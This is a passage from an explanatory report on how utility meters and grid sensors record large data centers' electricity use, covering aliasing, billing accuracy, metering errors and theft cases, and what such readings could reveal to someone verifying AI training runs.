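# What electricity meters and grid sensors show about large data centers and AI training

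## How is a large data center's electricity measured?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Before the AI boom, even the largest typically drew less than 100 megawatts (MW), according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026). Campuses for training AI models now range from about 300 MW to planned sites of 10,000 MW, comparable to the power demand of aluminium smelters and mid-sized cities.

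The companies that run the grid measure a large data center's electricity with several instruments, each installed for a different reason. These instruments report at very different speeds. A billing meter adds up energy over many minutes, while a recorder in the same substation may sample the voltage thousands of times a second. An instrument's speed largely determines what anyone can learn from its readings about the computing inside.

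### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) for large sites. Energy is power added up over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour and 25 MWh in fifteen minutes.

Dividing an energy reading by the length of its interval gives the average power, but doesn't show how the power varied within that interval. A site that drew 50 MW for half an hour and 150 MW for the next half hour would use 100 MWh, the same as a site that drew a steady 100 MW for the hour. Bashir and colleagues put the electricity use of American data centers in 2023 at 176 million MWh, which is an average of about 20,000 MW over the year.

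### From the transmission line to the servers

Power for a large site usually arrives on a high-voltage transmission line, at 100,000 volts (100 kV) or more. A main transformer, in a substation on or beside the site, steps the voltage down. The utility measures consumption for the bill near that transformer, at the delivery point, where the utility's wires end and the customer's begin. Either the utility or the customer can own the transformer, and which side of it the delivery point is on tends to depend on who does. The draft reliability rules that *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarised for the Texas grid operator provide for both cases.

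After the delivery point, the customer's own network carries the power to the server racks through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), battery-backed units that keep the computers running if the grid supply falters. In *Power Grid Infrastructure for AI Data Centers*, Sajadi, Za'ter and colleagues (2026) attribute 50 to 70 percent of a data center's energy to the computing equipment, up to 40 percent to cooling, and 10 to 12 percent to losses in the site's wiring and power conversion.

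The usual summary figure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Sajadi and colleagues give 1.05 to 1.15 for efficient modern sites and up to 1.6 for conventional ones. At a PUE of 1.1, the computers take 91 percent of the total, so the larger shares for cooling and losses presumably describe older or less efficient sites. A meter at the delivery point measures all the power used behind it, minus whatever the customer's own generators or batteries supply.

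### Who runs which part

The retail utility, overseen by state regulators, sells the data center its electricity and bills it. The transmission owner owns and maintains the high-voltage lines and substations. Texas RE's *NERC Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) defines the transmission operator as the entity that runs those facilities, or directs their operation, and is responsible for the reliability of the local system. One company can hold more than one of these roles. Dominion Energy, whose Virginia territory contains a very large concentration of data centers, owns transmission lines and sells retail power.

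A balancing authority keeps electricity supply and demand matched, moment by moment, across a defined area. In much of the United States, a regional transmission organization (RTO) does this and also runs the wholesale market and transmission system for many utilities. PJM, whose region includes Virginia, is one. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (Holland & Knight, 2026) lists five more under federal orders on large customers: SPP, NYISO, MISO, CAISO and ISO-NE. ERCOT does similar work for most of Texas. Elsewhere, mainly in the Southeast and parts of the West, individual utilities balance their own areas.

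The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the companies that operate power lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews those standards. A standard is binding once FERC approves it, and either body can then enforce it (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*).

Data centers have mostly been outside this system because NERC's rules bind utilities and grid operators, not their customers. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file the first standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year. The drafts Meier described cover sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above, and require disturbance recorders on the high-voltage side of the main transformer. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the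 standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

### The instruments

Four kinds of instrument measure a large data center's electricity. The speeds given for the last three come from *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

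| Instrument | Reporting interval | Quantity measured | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter | Commonly 15 minutes or an hour | Energy through the delivery point | Settling the bill |
| SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | 1 to 5 seconds | Power, voltage, current, and whether switches are open or closed | Letting control rooms watch and operate the grid |
| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | Size and angle of voltage and current, and grid frequency | Tracking slow power swings across a wide region |
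| Waveform recorder, such as a digital fault recorder (DFR) | Roughly 1,000 to tens of thousands of samples a second, usually only after a trigger | The voltage and current waves themselves | Reconstructing faults and checking power quality |

All four work from scaled-down copies of the voltage and current, made by small transformers on the high-voltage equipment. A revenue meter multiplies voltage by current and adds up the result over time to get energy. SCADA collects readings from the substation and sends them to the control room.

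A phasor measurement unit (PMU) relies on grid voltage being very nearly a sine wave, which repeats 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe. Such a wave has the form √2·X·cos(2πf₀t + φ), where f₀ is the grid frequency and t is time. At any given frequency, the size X and the angle φ describe the wave completely, and engineers call that pair a phasor. The PMU samples the wave thousands of times a second, estimates the phasor, and transmits only the estimate, with a precise time stamp that lets engineers compare readings from distant substations.

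A waveform recorder keeps the samples, which preserves far more detail but produces large files. Chatterjee and colleagues say continuous waveform monitoring remains rare because it burdens communication links, storage and processing.

### Why ordinary computing averages out

For most of the grid's history, nobody needed second-by-second readings from individual customers. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to load diversity, the tendency of unrelated fluctuations in demand to cancel out. A refrigerator switches on and off abruptly, but a million refrigerators do so at different times, so their total demand hardly changes. Air conditioners also cycle at staggered times, even when a heatwave makes them all work harder. On residential lines, the sum of customers' individual peaks is typically 1.4 to 3 times the peak of their combined demand.

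Conventional data centers also draw power smoothly. A cloud site runs tens or hundreds of millions of jobs that each use little power, and scheduling software staggers their starts, so the total changes over minutes or hours, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power draw of training clusters. Bashir and colleagues describe inference, which is answering users with a finished AI model, as similarly smooth, with demand that follows users' daily cycle.

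### Why training makes thousands of chips move together

Training a large model is a single job spread over thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In the common synchronous form, the GPUs repeat the same cycle. Each GPU runs its own share of the training data through the model and calculates how to change the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The GPUs then exchange and combine these corrections, so they all start the next cycle with the same updated model. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), the communication software makes every GPU wait until all of them have finished computing.

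GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they compute and much less while they wait and communicate. Because they all wait for one another, their power use drops at the same time. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites profiling studies in which computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of a typical cycle. In some model designs, communication takes up more than half of the cycle.

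This lockstep makes the swings in a site's demand much larger. The *Pre-Dispatch* paper models an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, as adding a 667-watt swing at the grid connection, including conversion losses. If 100,000 of them swing in step, the site's demand rises and falls by about 67 MW. If they swung at unrelated moments, demand would typically differ from its average by only about 0.1 MW, because the combined size of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of their number.

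The 67 MW figure is a high estimate because, in the model, every GPU goes from full power to idle in each cycle. Power will swing less in runs that overlap communication with computing. Every few minutes, a run may also pause to save a checkpoint (a copy of its state), restart after a fault, or stall. *EasyRider* reports that a large cluster's load can then fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second.

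Engineers describe repeated swings by their frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the iteration cycle of AI training is typically 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one cycle every one to ten seconds. Power also varies faster within the computing phase, and these swings may extend into the 5 to 59 Hz range. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a narrower range of 5 to 30 Hz for swings within the high-power phase. Some of this evidence comes from simulation, but the PNNL report also reproduces a load profile from a working AI data center that shows both the slow and fast cycles.

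*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that the cadence of a training run drifts, because overheating chips or congested network links can slow it by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. An oscillating load also does not prove that a data center is training AI, because badly tuned power electronics can make an ordinary data center's load oscillate.

### Sampling and aliasing

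An instrument that takes readings at regular intervals can follow a swing only if it takes more than two readings per cycle. The highest frequency it can represent, the Nyquist limit, is therefore half its sampling rate. This limit is 15 Hz for a PMU that reports 30 times a second and 60 Hz for one that reports 120 times a second. PMUs also filter their readings before reporting them, which weakens fast oscillations even at frequencies well below the limit. SCADA has a limit of 0.5 Hz with one reading a second and 0.1 Hz with one every five seconds, so most of the range of training cycles is too fast for it to follow.

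A swing above the limit can appear in the data at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. If the true frequency is f and the instrument takes F readings a second, the apparent frequency is |f − nF|, where n is the whole number that brings the result below F/2. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a 23 Hz oscillation measured by a PMU that reports 30 times a second, which appears at |23 − 30| = 7 Hz. An analyst with only the PMU data cannot recover the true frequency, because oscillations at 7, 23, 37 and 53 Hz would all appear at 7 Hz.

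The same thing can happen to a training cycle in SCADA. Suppose a site's load swings at 0.9 Hz and the control room receives an instantaneous reading every two seconds, or 0.5 readings a second. With n = 2, the apparent frequency is 0.1 Hz, so the readings show a ten-second wave that isn't in the load. If the load swung at exactly 1 Hz, every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle, and the load would look steady.

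### Averaging

Revenue meters instead record the total energy used over each interval, so fast swings in power largely cancel out. Each rise above the average offsets a dip below it, and only an incomplete cycle at the edge of the interval leaves a remainder. For a sinusoidal swing at frequency f, averaging over T seconds multiplies its size by |sin(πfT)|/(πfT). Since the sine is never greater than 1, at most 1/(πfT) of the swing remains.

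Averaging over a 15-minute (900-second) interval leaves at most 1/(π × 1 × 900), or about 0.035 percent, of a sinusoidal swing at 1 Hz. For a 100 MW swing, that is at most about 35 kilowatts (kW). A square-edged swing that spends half its time high and half low could leave a little more, up to about 56 kW. On a 500 MW campus, 35 kW is 0.007 percent of the load, and routine changes in cooling would hide it. Hourly intervals reduce the 35 kW limit to about 9 kW.

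Slower changes show up much more clearly in 15-minute averages. If a checkpoint cuts a site's power from 500 MW to 50 MW for 30 seconds, the 15-minute average falls by 15 MW, or 3 percent. If a training run raises the site's power by 300 MW for a week, every full interval in that week shows the whole increase.

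## What does the revenue meter record?

The utility calculates a data center's bill from the energy totals that the revenue meter stores, usually every 15 minutes or every hour.

Texas has two sets of rules for such meters. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) covers the meters that ERCOT reads itself, most of them at power plants. ERCOT's market protocols (2025) set looser requirements for ordinary customers' meters, which local utilities read. Most data centers belong to the second group, but one that shares its grid connection with a power plant can fall into the first.

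### From a high-voltage line to a reading

Small voltage transformers and current transformers scale down the line's voltage and current for the meter. ERCOT requires current transformers that deliver 5 amps when the line carries its rated current. Voltage transformers typically deliver 115 or 69 volts.

Transmission lines carry power on three wires, called phases. The meter multiplies each phase's voltage by its current, many times a second, and adds the three products to get the power at that moment:

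p(t) = v₁i₁ + v₂i₂ + v₃i₃

Adding up p(t) over the interval gives the energy.

Suppose a site draws 100 MW from a 138 kV line. If voltage and current rise and fall together, each phase carries about 418 amps at about 79,700 volts to ground. A 120:1 current transformer reduces the current to about 3.5 amps, and a 700:1 voltage transformer reduces the voltage to about 114 volts. The total power at the meter's terminals across the three phases is then about 1,190 watts. Multiplying by 120 × 700, or 84,000, gives the site's 100 MW.

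Because the multiplier is so large, a small wiring mistake can badly distort the bill. *Transformer Rated Metering 101* (Wood, 2025), a presentation from a metering company, lists several such faults, including current transformers mounted backwards and the wrong setting on a transformer with two ratios. The Californian utility PG&E warns that poor grounding can let stray current flow through the meter and cause significant billing errors.

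The meter also records reactive energy. Motors, transformers and some power electronics draw current that is out of step with the voltage, so part of the power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing net work. If V and I are the voltage and current on one phase and θ is the angle between them, the real power is VI cos θ, the reactive power is VI sin θ, and the power factor is cos θ. At a power factor of 0.95, a 100 MW load has about 33 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of reactive power.

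ERCOT requires separate channels for real energy leaving the grid, real energy entering it, and reactive energy in each direction. A change in the ratio of reactive to real energy can indicate that the mix of equipment has changed, perhaps because more cooling motors are running, but it provides very little information about the computing.

### Accuracy

ANSI, the American standards institute, defines a meter's accuracy class by its permitted error at full load, so a class 0.2 meter must be within 0.2 percent of the true value at that load. ANSI has merged its separate standard for these classes, C12.20, into its general metering code, C12.1-2024. ERCOT requires class 0.2 for the meters it reads.

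The current and voltage transformers add their own errors. ERCOT's standard accuracy class for both is 0.3 percent, with 0.15 percent as an option. Wood describes 0.3 as the historic class for revenue metering and says utilities increasingly use 0.15.

If all three errors reached their limits in the same direction, the total would be 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 percent, or 0.8 MW on a 100 MW load. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined figure is √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.47 percent. With the better transformers, the two figures fall to 0.5 and 0.29 percent.

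Changes in load are easier to measure than the exact load, because a slightly inaccurate transformer shifts all readings at similar loads by about the same percentage. Very low loads are an exception because, according to ERCOT's guide, they may fall outside the range in which a current transformer has been shown to be accurate. This could affect readings from a new campus's first weeks, when it draws only a small part of its planned load.

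If the meter is on the low-voltage side of a transformer and the delivery point is on the high-voltage side, the utility programs the meter to add the energy lost between them. Part of that loss is constant while the transformer is energised, and the rest grows with the square of the current. In an ERCOT example, a transformer rated at roughly 12 MW has a constant loss of 22 kW and loses a further 51 kW at full load. The total is about 0.6 percent of the rating, similar in size to the metering errors, so an analyst needs to know whether a reading includes this correction.

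### Intervals, clocks and remote reading

The meter stores the total at the end of each interval and starts a new total. Texas uses 15-minute intervals that end on the hour and at 15, 30 and 45 minutes past. Great Britain's market uses half-hour intervals.

ERCOT's protocols require new and replacement interval recorders to be able to record five-minute totals. A Texas utility could therefore get finer readings from many existing meters by reprogramming them, although the protocols don't require the meters to have enough memory to store those readings for long.

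Many meters store each total as a number of counts, each standing for a fixed amount of energy. ERCOT requires meters to have room for at least 4,000 counts in 15 minutes, and recommends that normal flow use at least a quarter of the maximum. If a site used 25 MWh in that time, a meter that just met both figures would register 1,000 counts of 25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) each. The smallest change it could register would be 0.1 MW averaged over the interval.

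Clock errors can matter more. ERCOT allows the clock in a utility-read meter to be off by 5 percent of the 15-minute interval, or 45 seconds, and the clock in a meter that ERCOT reads to be off by 1 percent, or 9 seconds. If a site's load rises by 300 MW and the clock is off by 45 seconds, the meter assigns 3.75 MWh to the wrong interval, which shifts that interval's average power by 15 MW. Interval data can't show which of two events a few seconds apart came first.

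The meters that ERCOT reads must hold at least 45 days of 15-minute data, after which new readings overwrite the oldest. ERCOT typically collects the data once a day over a communications link.

These meters also keep a log of events, which ERCOT collects along with the energy readings. The log includes power failures, clock changes, reprogramming, and drops in voltage below a threshold that the utility sets between 75 and 85 percent of normal. The utility can also set a delay of up to ten seconds, so a brief dip may leave no entry. If the log contains a voltage drop just before the load fell, a grid disturbance is a more likely explanation than a finished job.

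### Missing and faulty readings

Before billing, the utility or grid operator checks the readings and fills any gaps, a process called validation, editing and estimation. In Texas, the utility does this for the meters it reads, and ERCOT doesn't repeat the checks.

When one of its own meters fails, ERCOT first uses the backup meter. If that has failed too, ERCOT estimates the missing values from whatever data it considers best. In an example from its guide, lightning destroys a meter and its backup, but the SCADA readings survive. In an earlier comparable period, SCADA recorded 30 MWh and the revenue meter recorded 26 MWh. ERCOT therefore multiplies the later SCADA reading of 35 MWh by 26/30 to get an estimate of 30.3 MWh.

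In a second example, a current transformer fails on one of three phases. If test reports show that the load is normally balanced, the two working phases account for two-thirds of the energy, so ERCOT multiplies the reading by 1.5.

Both methods are reasonable for billing, but they assume the site behaved normally during the gap. Anyone looking for unusual activity would need to know which values are estimates.

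### Several delivery points and many tenants

A large campus may have several delivery points, each with its own meter. An analyst finds the campus's total by adding the meters' readings for each interval. Adding each meter's highest reading usually overstates the campus's peak, because the meters may peak at different times. If one building peaks at 200 MW while another draws 120 MW, and they later swap, the sum of the peaks is 400 MW but the campus never draws more than 320 MW.

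The list of meters also has to be complete. If an operator moves 150 MW of work from one building to another and the analyst has data for only the first, the work will appear to have stopped. The tariff determines whether the utility bills the delivery points together or separately, so a single bill may not cover the whole campus.

A colocation company owns a data center and rents space and power to other companies. The colocation company is the utility's customer, and one revenue meter may cover all of its tenants. If one tenant starts a 40 MW training run as another shuts down 40 MW of servers, the total hardly changes. The colocation company may have its own meters for each tenant, but the utility's meter records only the total.

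### On-site generators and batteries

At a site with its own generators or batteries, the reading for any interval is a net figure:

metered import = site's consumption − on-site generation − battery discharge + battery charging

A campus that uses 300 MW and generates 200 MW from its own gas turbines imports 100 MW from the grid. If the operator raises the turbines' output by 50 MW, the import falls to 50 MW, as it would if the operator shut down 50 MW of servers.

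Batteries affect the metered total less over long periods because they have to recharge. Over weeks, their losses raise it slightly. On-site generators can lower the total indefinitely, and a campus that generates all its own power may import almost nothing.

When a site both imports and exports power, the final settlement figure can contain less information than the meter readings. For example, a site might import 100 MW for half of a 15-minute interval and export 100 MW for the other half. A two-way meter would record 12.5 MWh in each direction, but if the grid operator subtracts one from the other, the net figure is zero.

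ERCOT combines generation and load in this way only at certain sites, such as those where the two share a single connection point or connect at the same voltage in the same substation. They can also connect through a common switchyard at points no more than 400 yards apart, if the generators are large enough to supply all of the plant's load. In general, the combined generation and load must each have a meter where they connect to the grid, so separate records of the two can exist even when the bill uses only the difference.

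When a large load shares a generator's grid connection, a meter at that point may not show the load's consumption separately. ERCOT's April 2025 protocols included an approved change, not yet in operation, that would require a separate meter for some such loads. The change covers only loads that register to adjust their consumption on ERCOT's instructions, and everyone who uses power behind the connection must consent in writing.

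### What weeks of readings show

A reading of 25 MWh in 15 minutes means the site drew an average of 100 MW. It also limits how much the draw could have varied within the interval. If the site has no on-site supply and cannot draw more than 120 MW, it could have been completely off for at most 2.5 minutes, because using 25 MWh at 120 MW takes the other 12.5 minutes.

Much more emerges over weeks or months. The table gives readings for an invented campus with no generators or batteries in use.

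| Period | Energy in a typical 15 minutes | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 3 | 5 MWh | 20 MW |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 15 MWh | 60 MW |
| Weeks 7 to 9 | 30 MWh | 120 MW |
| Weeks 10 to 15 | 62.5 MWh | 250 MW |
| Six hours in week 16 | 7.5 MWh | 30 MW |
| Rest of week 16 | 62.5 MWh | 250 MW |

The early steps look like commissioning, in which the operator brings parts of the campus into service one after another. They give a good idea of when new capacity became active and set a lower limit on how much power the site can use. They don't prove that servers were running, because engineers often test a new building's power and cooling with load banks, large electric heaters that simulate the demand of computers.

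From week 10 the campus runs at a steady 250 MW. Utilities measure steadiness with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power over the same period. Even in week 16, with its six-hour drop, the campus uses 40,680 of the 42,000 MWh it would have used at a constant 250 MW, a load factor of 97 percent.

A long training run could produce a high load factor, but so could a series of shorter runs or a cryptocurrency mine. Electricity use at a site that answers users' requests would normally rise and fall with their daily cycle, although the operator could fill the quiet hours with other work. A high load factor therefore makes some explanations less likely but doesn't identify the cause.

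A real profile would also vary more than the table shows. Even if the computers drew a constant 227 MW, hot weather that raised the site's PUE from 1.10 to 1.15 would add about 11 MW to the metered load.

The six-hour drop in week 16 could be a fault, planned maintenance or a gap between jobs. If the campus had backup generators, it could also be a load transfer, with the computers still running on power that the meter doesn't measure. The analyst can't tell the cause from the length of the drop and would need the operator's logs or generator readings.

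How clearly the meter data show a shorter interruption depends more on the recording interval. Suppose the load falls from 250 MW to 30 MW for 20 minutes, starting on the hour. With 15-minute data, the first interval averages 30 MW, the second about 177 MW, and the next two 250 MW, which suggests a brief, deep drop. Hourly data show only an average of about 177 MW, the same as if the operator had shut down 73 MW of equipment for the whole hour.

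The fast power swings of a training run average out over either interval. The meter doesn't record which job ran, which chips were in use or who was using them, so two jobs that use the same energy in every interval produce identical readings.

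## Can the customer falsify the revenue meter?

A large customer would probably struggle to keep a revenue meter reading falsely low, because the utility usually controls the meter and can compare its readings with others taken further up the line. But this only helps if someone makes the comparison. In Ireland, the network company under-recorded a Meta data center's electricity use for 18 months, until Meta reported the problem.

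A reading can mislead because someone tampered with the meter or its data, because the meter was calibrated or wired incorrectly by mistake, or because an accurate meter covers only part of the load. A customer who steals electricity and one who hides a training run would both want a low reading, so protections against underpayment at least guard against readings that are too low.

### Protections at the meter

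The customer normally neither owns nor reads the meter. ESB Networks' *Meter Reading Policy* makes the company responsible for every electricity meter in Ireland. ESB Networks reads large customers' 15-minute meters remotely, checks the data and passes it to the supplier that sends the bill. In Texas, ERCOT (2010) allowed only the company that owns the wires to submit settlement readings.

Utilities also lock the meter's cabinet and fit seals that break when someone opens it. Under an older version of ERCOT's protocols, the utility's inspector applies numbered seals supplied by ERCOT, so a substitute's number wouldn't match the records. A seal can't keep anyone out, and it reveals an intrusion only when an inspector next looks at it.

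The wiring between the meter and its current and voltage transformers needs protection too. For the meters it reads itself, ERCOT bars splices in this wiring except at terminal blocks. It also doesn't allow the relays that protect the substation to share the metering circuit.

The utility can also check the meter's event log. If the log records reprogramming on a day when no technician was due to visit, the utility has a reason to inspect the meter.

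Passwords limit who can change the meter's settings. On an authenticated communications link, the meter also attaches to each message a code calculated with a secret key. The receiving computer uses the code to confirm that the message came from that meter and that nobody altered it on the way. A meter with a faulty current transformer would still send wrong readings that pass this check, because the code doesn't verify the measurement itself.

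Periodic tests can catch errors of that kind. ERCOT's guide requires the meters it covers to be accurate to within 0.15 percent at the full test current and at a tenth of it, when voltage and current are in step. The testers' own instruments must be certified at least once a year, traceable to the US national measurement institute. Annual tests also check that the meter and wiring don't overload the current transformers, although ERCOT can waive that check. The utility must verify the wiring at least every three years, so a wiring fault could last for years if nothing else revealed it.

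The Public Utility Commission of Texas requires ordinary customers' meters to meet industry standards and be easy to reach for testing and inspection, under its rules in the *Texas Administrative Code*.

A backup meter provides a second reading to compare with the revenue meter's in every interval. Two class 0.2 meters on the same circuit should agree to within about 0.4 percent at full load. But if they share current transformers, a transformer fault will shift both readings by the same percentage, so the meters will still agree.

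### Comparing the meter with the substation

To check the transformers and wiring as well as the meter, the utility needs a measurement from separate equipment. The usual place to get one is the substation at the other end of the line. Energy that leaves the substation must either reach a customer's meter or turn into heat in the wires, so the utility can calculate how much is missing:

unexplained gap = substation reading − line losses − customer's reading

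Suppose measurements at the substation show 100 MW entering a feeder line that serves only one data center, while the customer's meter shows 95 MW. If engineers calculate that the line loses 1 MW, the unexplained gap is 100 − 1 − 95 = 4 MW.

Measurement error could account for some of that. If the substation reading is accurate to 1 percent, it could be off by 1 MW. That tolerance is looser than the limits for a revenue meter, but ERCOT's metering guide doesn't apply to measurements taken for local monitoring and control. The worst-case error of 0.8 percent for the revenue meter and its transformers adds about 0.8 MW. Assuming another 0.2 MW for uncertainty in the line losses, these errors total at most 2 MW, or half of the gap.

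If the customer's meter had shown 97.5 MW, the 1.5 MW gap would have been much harder to interpret. Independent errors would typically combine to about 1.1 MW, so the gap would have been a little suspicious but well short of proof.

The calculation can't show which instrument is wrong or whether anyone acted dishonestly. The size of the gap sometimes gives a clue. If the gap is close to a third of the load, the meter may have lost the signal from one of its three phases. Otherwise an engineer has to test both ends of the line.

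Comparing the readings with past balances makes the check more sensitive. If the two readings have differed by about 1.3 MW for a year, a sudden rise to 2.5 MW deserves investigation, even though losses and permitted errors could account for up to 3 MW.

Short discrepancies are easy to miss when the utility balances energy over a long period. If the meter at a 100 MW site failed to record 50 MW for ten minutes, it would miss 8.3 MWh, only 0.35 percent of the 2,400 MWh the site uses in a day. A 15-minute balance would show an average gap of 33 MW if the whole event fell within one interval. But the clocks at both ends would have to agree closely, because any mismatch creates false gaps whenever the load changes quickly.

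### Electricity theft by cryptocurrency miners

Electricity is one of the main costs of cryptocurrency mining, so miners have a strong reason to steal it. Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, told parliament that miners had used electricity illegally at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025). The national utility, TNB, lost RM4.57 billion, which the German broadcaster DW put at more than $1 billion. That averages about RM330,000 per site, so the total came from many fairly small operations.

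In Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026), Fadillah credits customers' smart meters and the meters on their local transformers with finding more electricity theft of all kinds. A transformer meter lets the utility run an energy balance on a small group of customers, which makes theft much easier to spot. A 50 kW mining room would be 10 percent of the load on a transformer supplying 500 kW, but only 0.05 percent of the load on a 100 MW feeder.

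Detected cases rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. Fadillah attributes the rise to better detection, but an increase in theft could also have contributed. The 5,133 cases over those years involved losses of only RM41 million. Even if miners were responsible for every case, that would be less than 1 percent of what TNB lost to mining, so most of the mining losses were presumably discovered in other ways. The authorities also use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for heat from mining machines, and TNB keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises.

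In Bulgaria, the distribution company ERM Zapad calculates its energy balance every day. It expects technical losses of 2 to 3 percent and treats substantially larger losses as possible theft, according to Money.bg's *От битови нарушения към криптоферми* ("From household violations to crypto farms"). An inspection using the company's remote reading system uncovered an illegal distillery stealing just 150 to 200 kWh a day, an average of 6 to 8 kW.

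Two illegal mining operations nevertheless ran for weeks on the company's network. One, in a former shoe factory in Kyustendil, produced cryptocurrency worth more than 1.3 million leva (about €665,000) in under two months. The other, in the village of Herakovo, produced more than 1.5 million leva worth in about two and a half months. It drew 1.5 to 2 MW, which implies that it used roughly 2,700 to 3,600 MWh over that time. A theft that large should be obvious in a village network's daily balance, so the delay may have come from finding the site and getting access to it. On the 100 MW feeder in the example above, a 2 MW theft would be at the limit of what errors could explain.

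### Accurate meters, incomplete records

At Meta's data center in Clonee, near Dublin, the utility missed part of a much larger load without any theft or faulty measurement. According to The Journal's *Meta paying back sizeable electricity bill after ESB error* (2023), ESB Networks energised two new transformers at the site, but its staff never sent the new meters' details to the department that registers them. The meters measured the electricity, but ESB Networks didn't pass their readings to the supplier. When Meta queried its low bills, a technician recovered readings directly from the equipment, and the company reconstructed consumption back to August 2021.

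The size of the error is unclear. Karen Trant, an official at the Irish energy regulator, described "an underusage of somewhere in the region of 7%" at a parliamentary hearing (Oireachtas, 2023). But Data Center Dynamics' *Meta begins paying underpaid Irish data center electricity bill* says that only 7 percent of the site's energy use was recorded. Trant's words better fit a 7 percent shortfall in recorded use, although she was still waiting for the utility's incident report.

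Even a 7 percent shortfall is larger than the gap in the feeder example, so a comparison with the substation should have revealed it. Either nobody made that comparison or nobody acted on the result. Meta had no apparent wish to hide its consumption and reported the error itself, which a customer with something to conceal would not have done. Trant told the committee that ESB Networks was confident the problem wasn't systemic but couldn't guarantee it hadn't happened elsewhere. A wider review had found no sign of a systemic problem when The Journal reported on it.

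A water utility in the US state of Georgia made a similar mistake. It didn't know about one water connection at a QTS data center site and hadn't linked another to a billing account (Jacobs, *A data center used 29 million gallons of water without a bill*). The county investigated after nearby residents complained of low water pressure. Estimates of how long the water went unbilled range from 4 to 15 months.

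On-site generators can also make the reading incomplete, and using them is often legal and profitable. American data centers already cut their grid use during the few hours that determine some of their charges, according to CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts*. The Houston power company NRG Energy estimates that a large Texas data center can avoid $33.4 million in transmission costs by staying off the grid for one hour a year. The operator can do this by reducing computing or starting its backup generators. An energy balance would show no discrepancy either way, because the meter accurately records the power drawn from the grid.

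### Billing and independent verification

A utility mainly needs to collect the right amount of money, and it can often do so late. At Clonee, the supplier used the recovered readings to bill Meta later for the missing energy. But someone checking whether a company has paused a training run might need the answer within days.

Small errors also matter less to a utility than to someone looking for hidden GPUs. If the meter on a 100 MW site under-records by 2 MW for 30 days, it misses 1,440 MWh. At an assumed price of $70 per MWh, that is about $100,000 on a monthly bill of roughly $5 million. The same 2 MW could run about 1,300 GPUs, assuming each uses 1.5 kW, including its share of server and cooling power. On a 1,000 MW campus, a 2 percent error could conceal about 13,000 GPUs.

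An outside verifier would also have to trust the utility, which may own the meter, store its readings and estimate missing values. Readings can be corrupted even after a meter has recorded them correctly. In March 2026, a software upgrade at ESB Networks corrupted the processing of some household readings, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. One customer's account showed 13,000 kWh for a single day when her own app showed 9 kWh, according to The Irish Times' *ESB Networks apologises for smart meter glitch* (2026). Customers noticed because the numbers were absurd, but a 2 percent error at a data center would attract much less attention.

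Outside users of these data already depend on the utility. Ireland's statistics office uses meter data from ESB Networks for its annual figures on data centers, according to CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*. That is reasonable for national statistics, but it would be less reassuring to a verifier who suspected the utility of helping the customer, perhaps because the data center was its largest source of revenue or because the same government controlled both.

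Some data center operators have good meters of their own. Vantage Data Centers, for example, uses utility-grade meters to bill its tenants, according to SEL, a manufacturer. Comparing the total from these meters with the utility's reading could reveal honest mistakes, but the operator controls the meters and could supply false data from them.

A verifier could rely less on both companies by installing its own meter at the delivery point, with separate transformers and its own seals. A cheaper option is to attend the utility's tests. ERCOT's guide already lets interested parties request advance notice of these tests in writing. The verifier could also compare the revenue meter with substation readings held by a different company. If one company owns both the meter and the substation, the comparison can still expose a faulty instrument or a dishonest customer, but gives little protection against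 a dishonest utility.

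## What do grid control rooms see in real time?

To check the revenue meter, a verifier could start with the readings that grid control rooms already receive. If a large data center has its own grid connection, grid operators can usually see within seconds how much power it draws and whether its circuit breakers are open. They generally can't see why its demand changed, and a smaller data center may not appear separately in their readings.

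### From the substation to the control room

Suppose a campus in PJM's region draws 200 MW through its own substation. The substation's current and voltage transformers feed a transducer, which produces a small signal proportional to the power. In newer substations, a digital relay or meter often replaces the transducer. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer, converts the signal to a number and stores it with the site's other readings, such as voltage and the position of each breaker.

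The transmission owner's SCADA system polls the RTU every few seconds, often using the DNP3 protocol. The reading enters the owner's energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that estimates the state of the grid and warns of overloads. A second protocol, ICCP, carries the reading over a private network to PJM's own EMS. PJM (2025) sets the rules for these links in its manual on control centers and data exchange.

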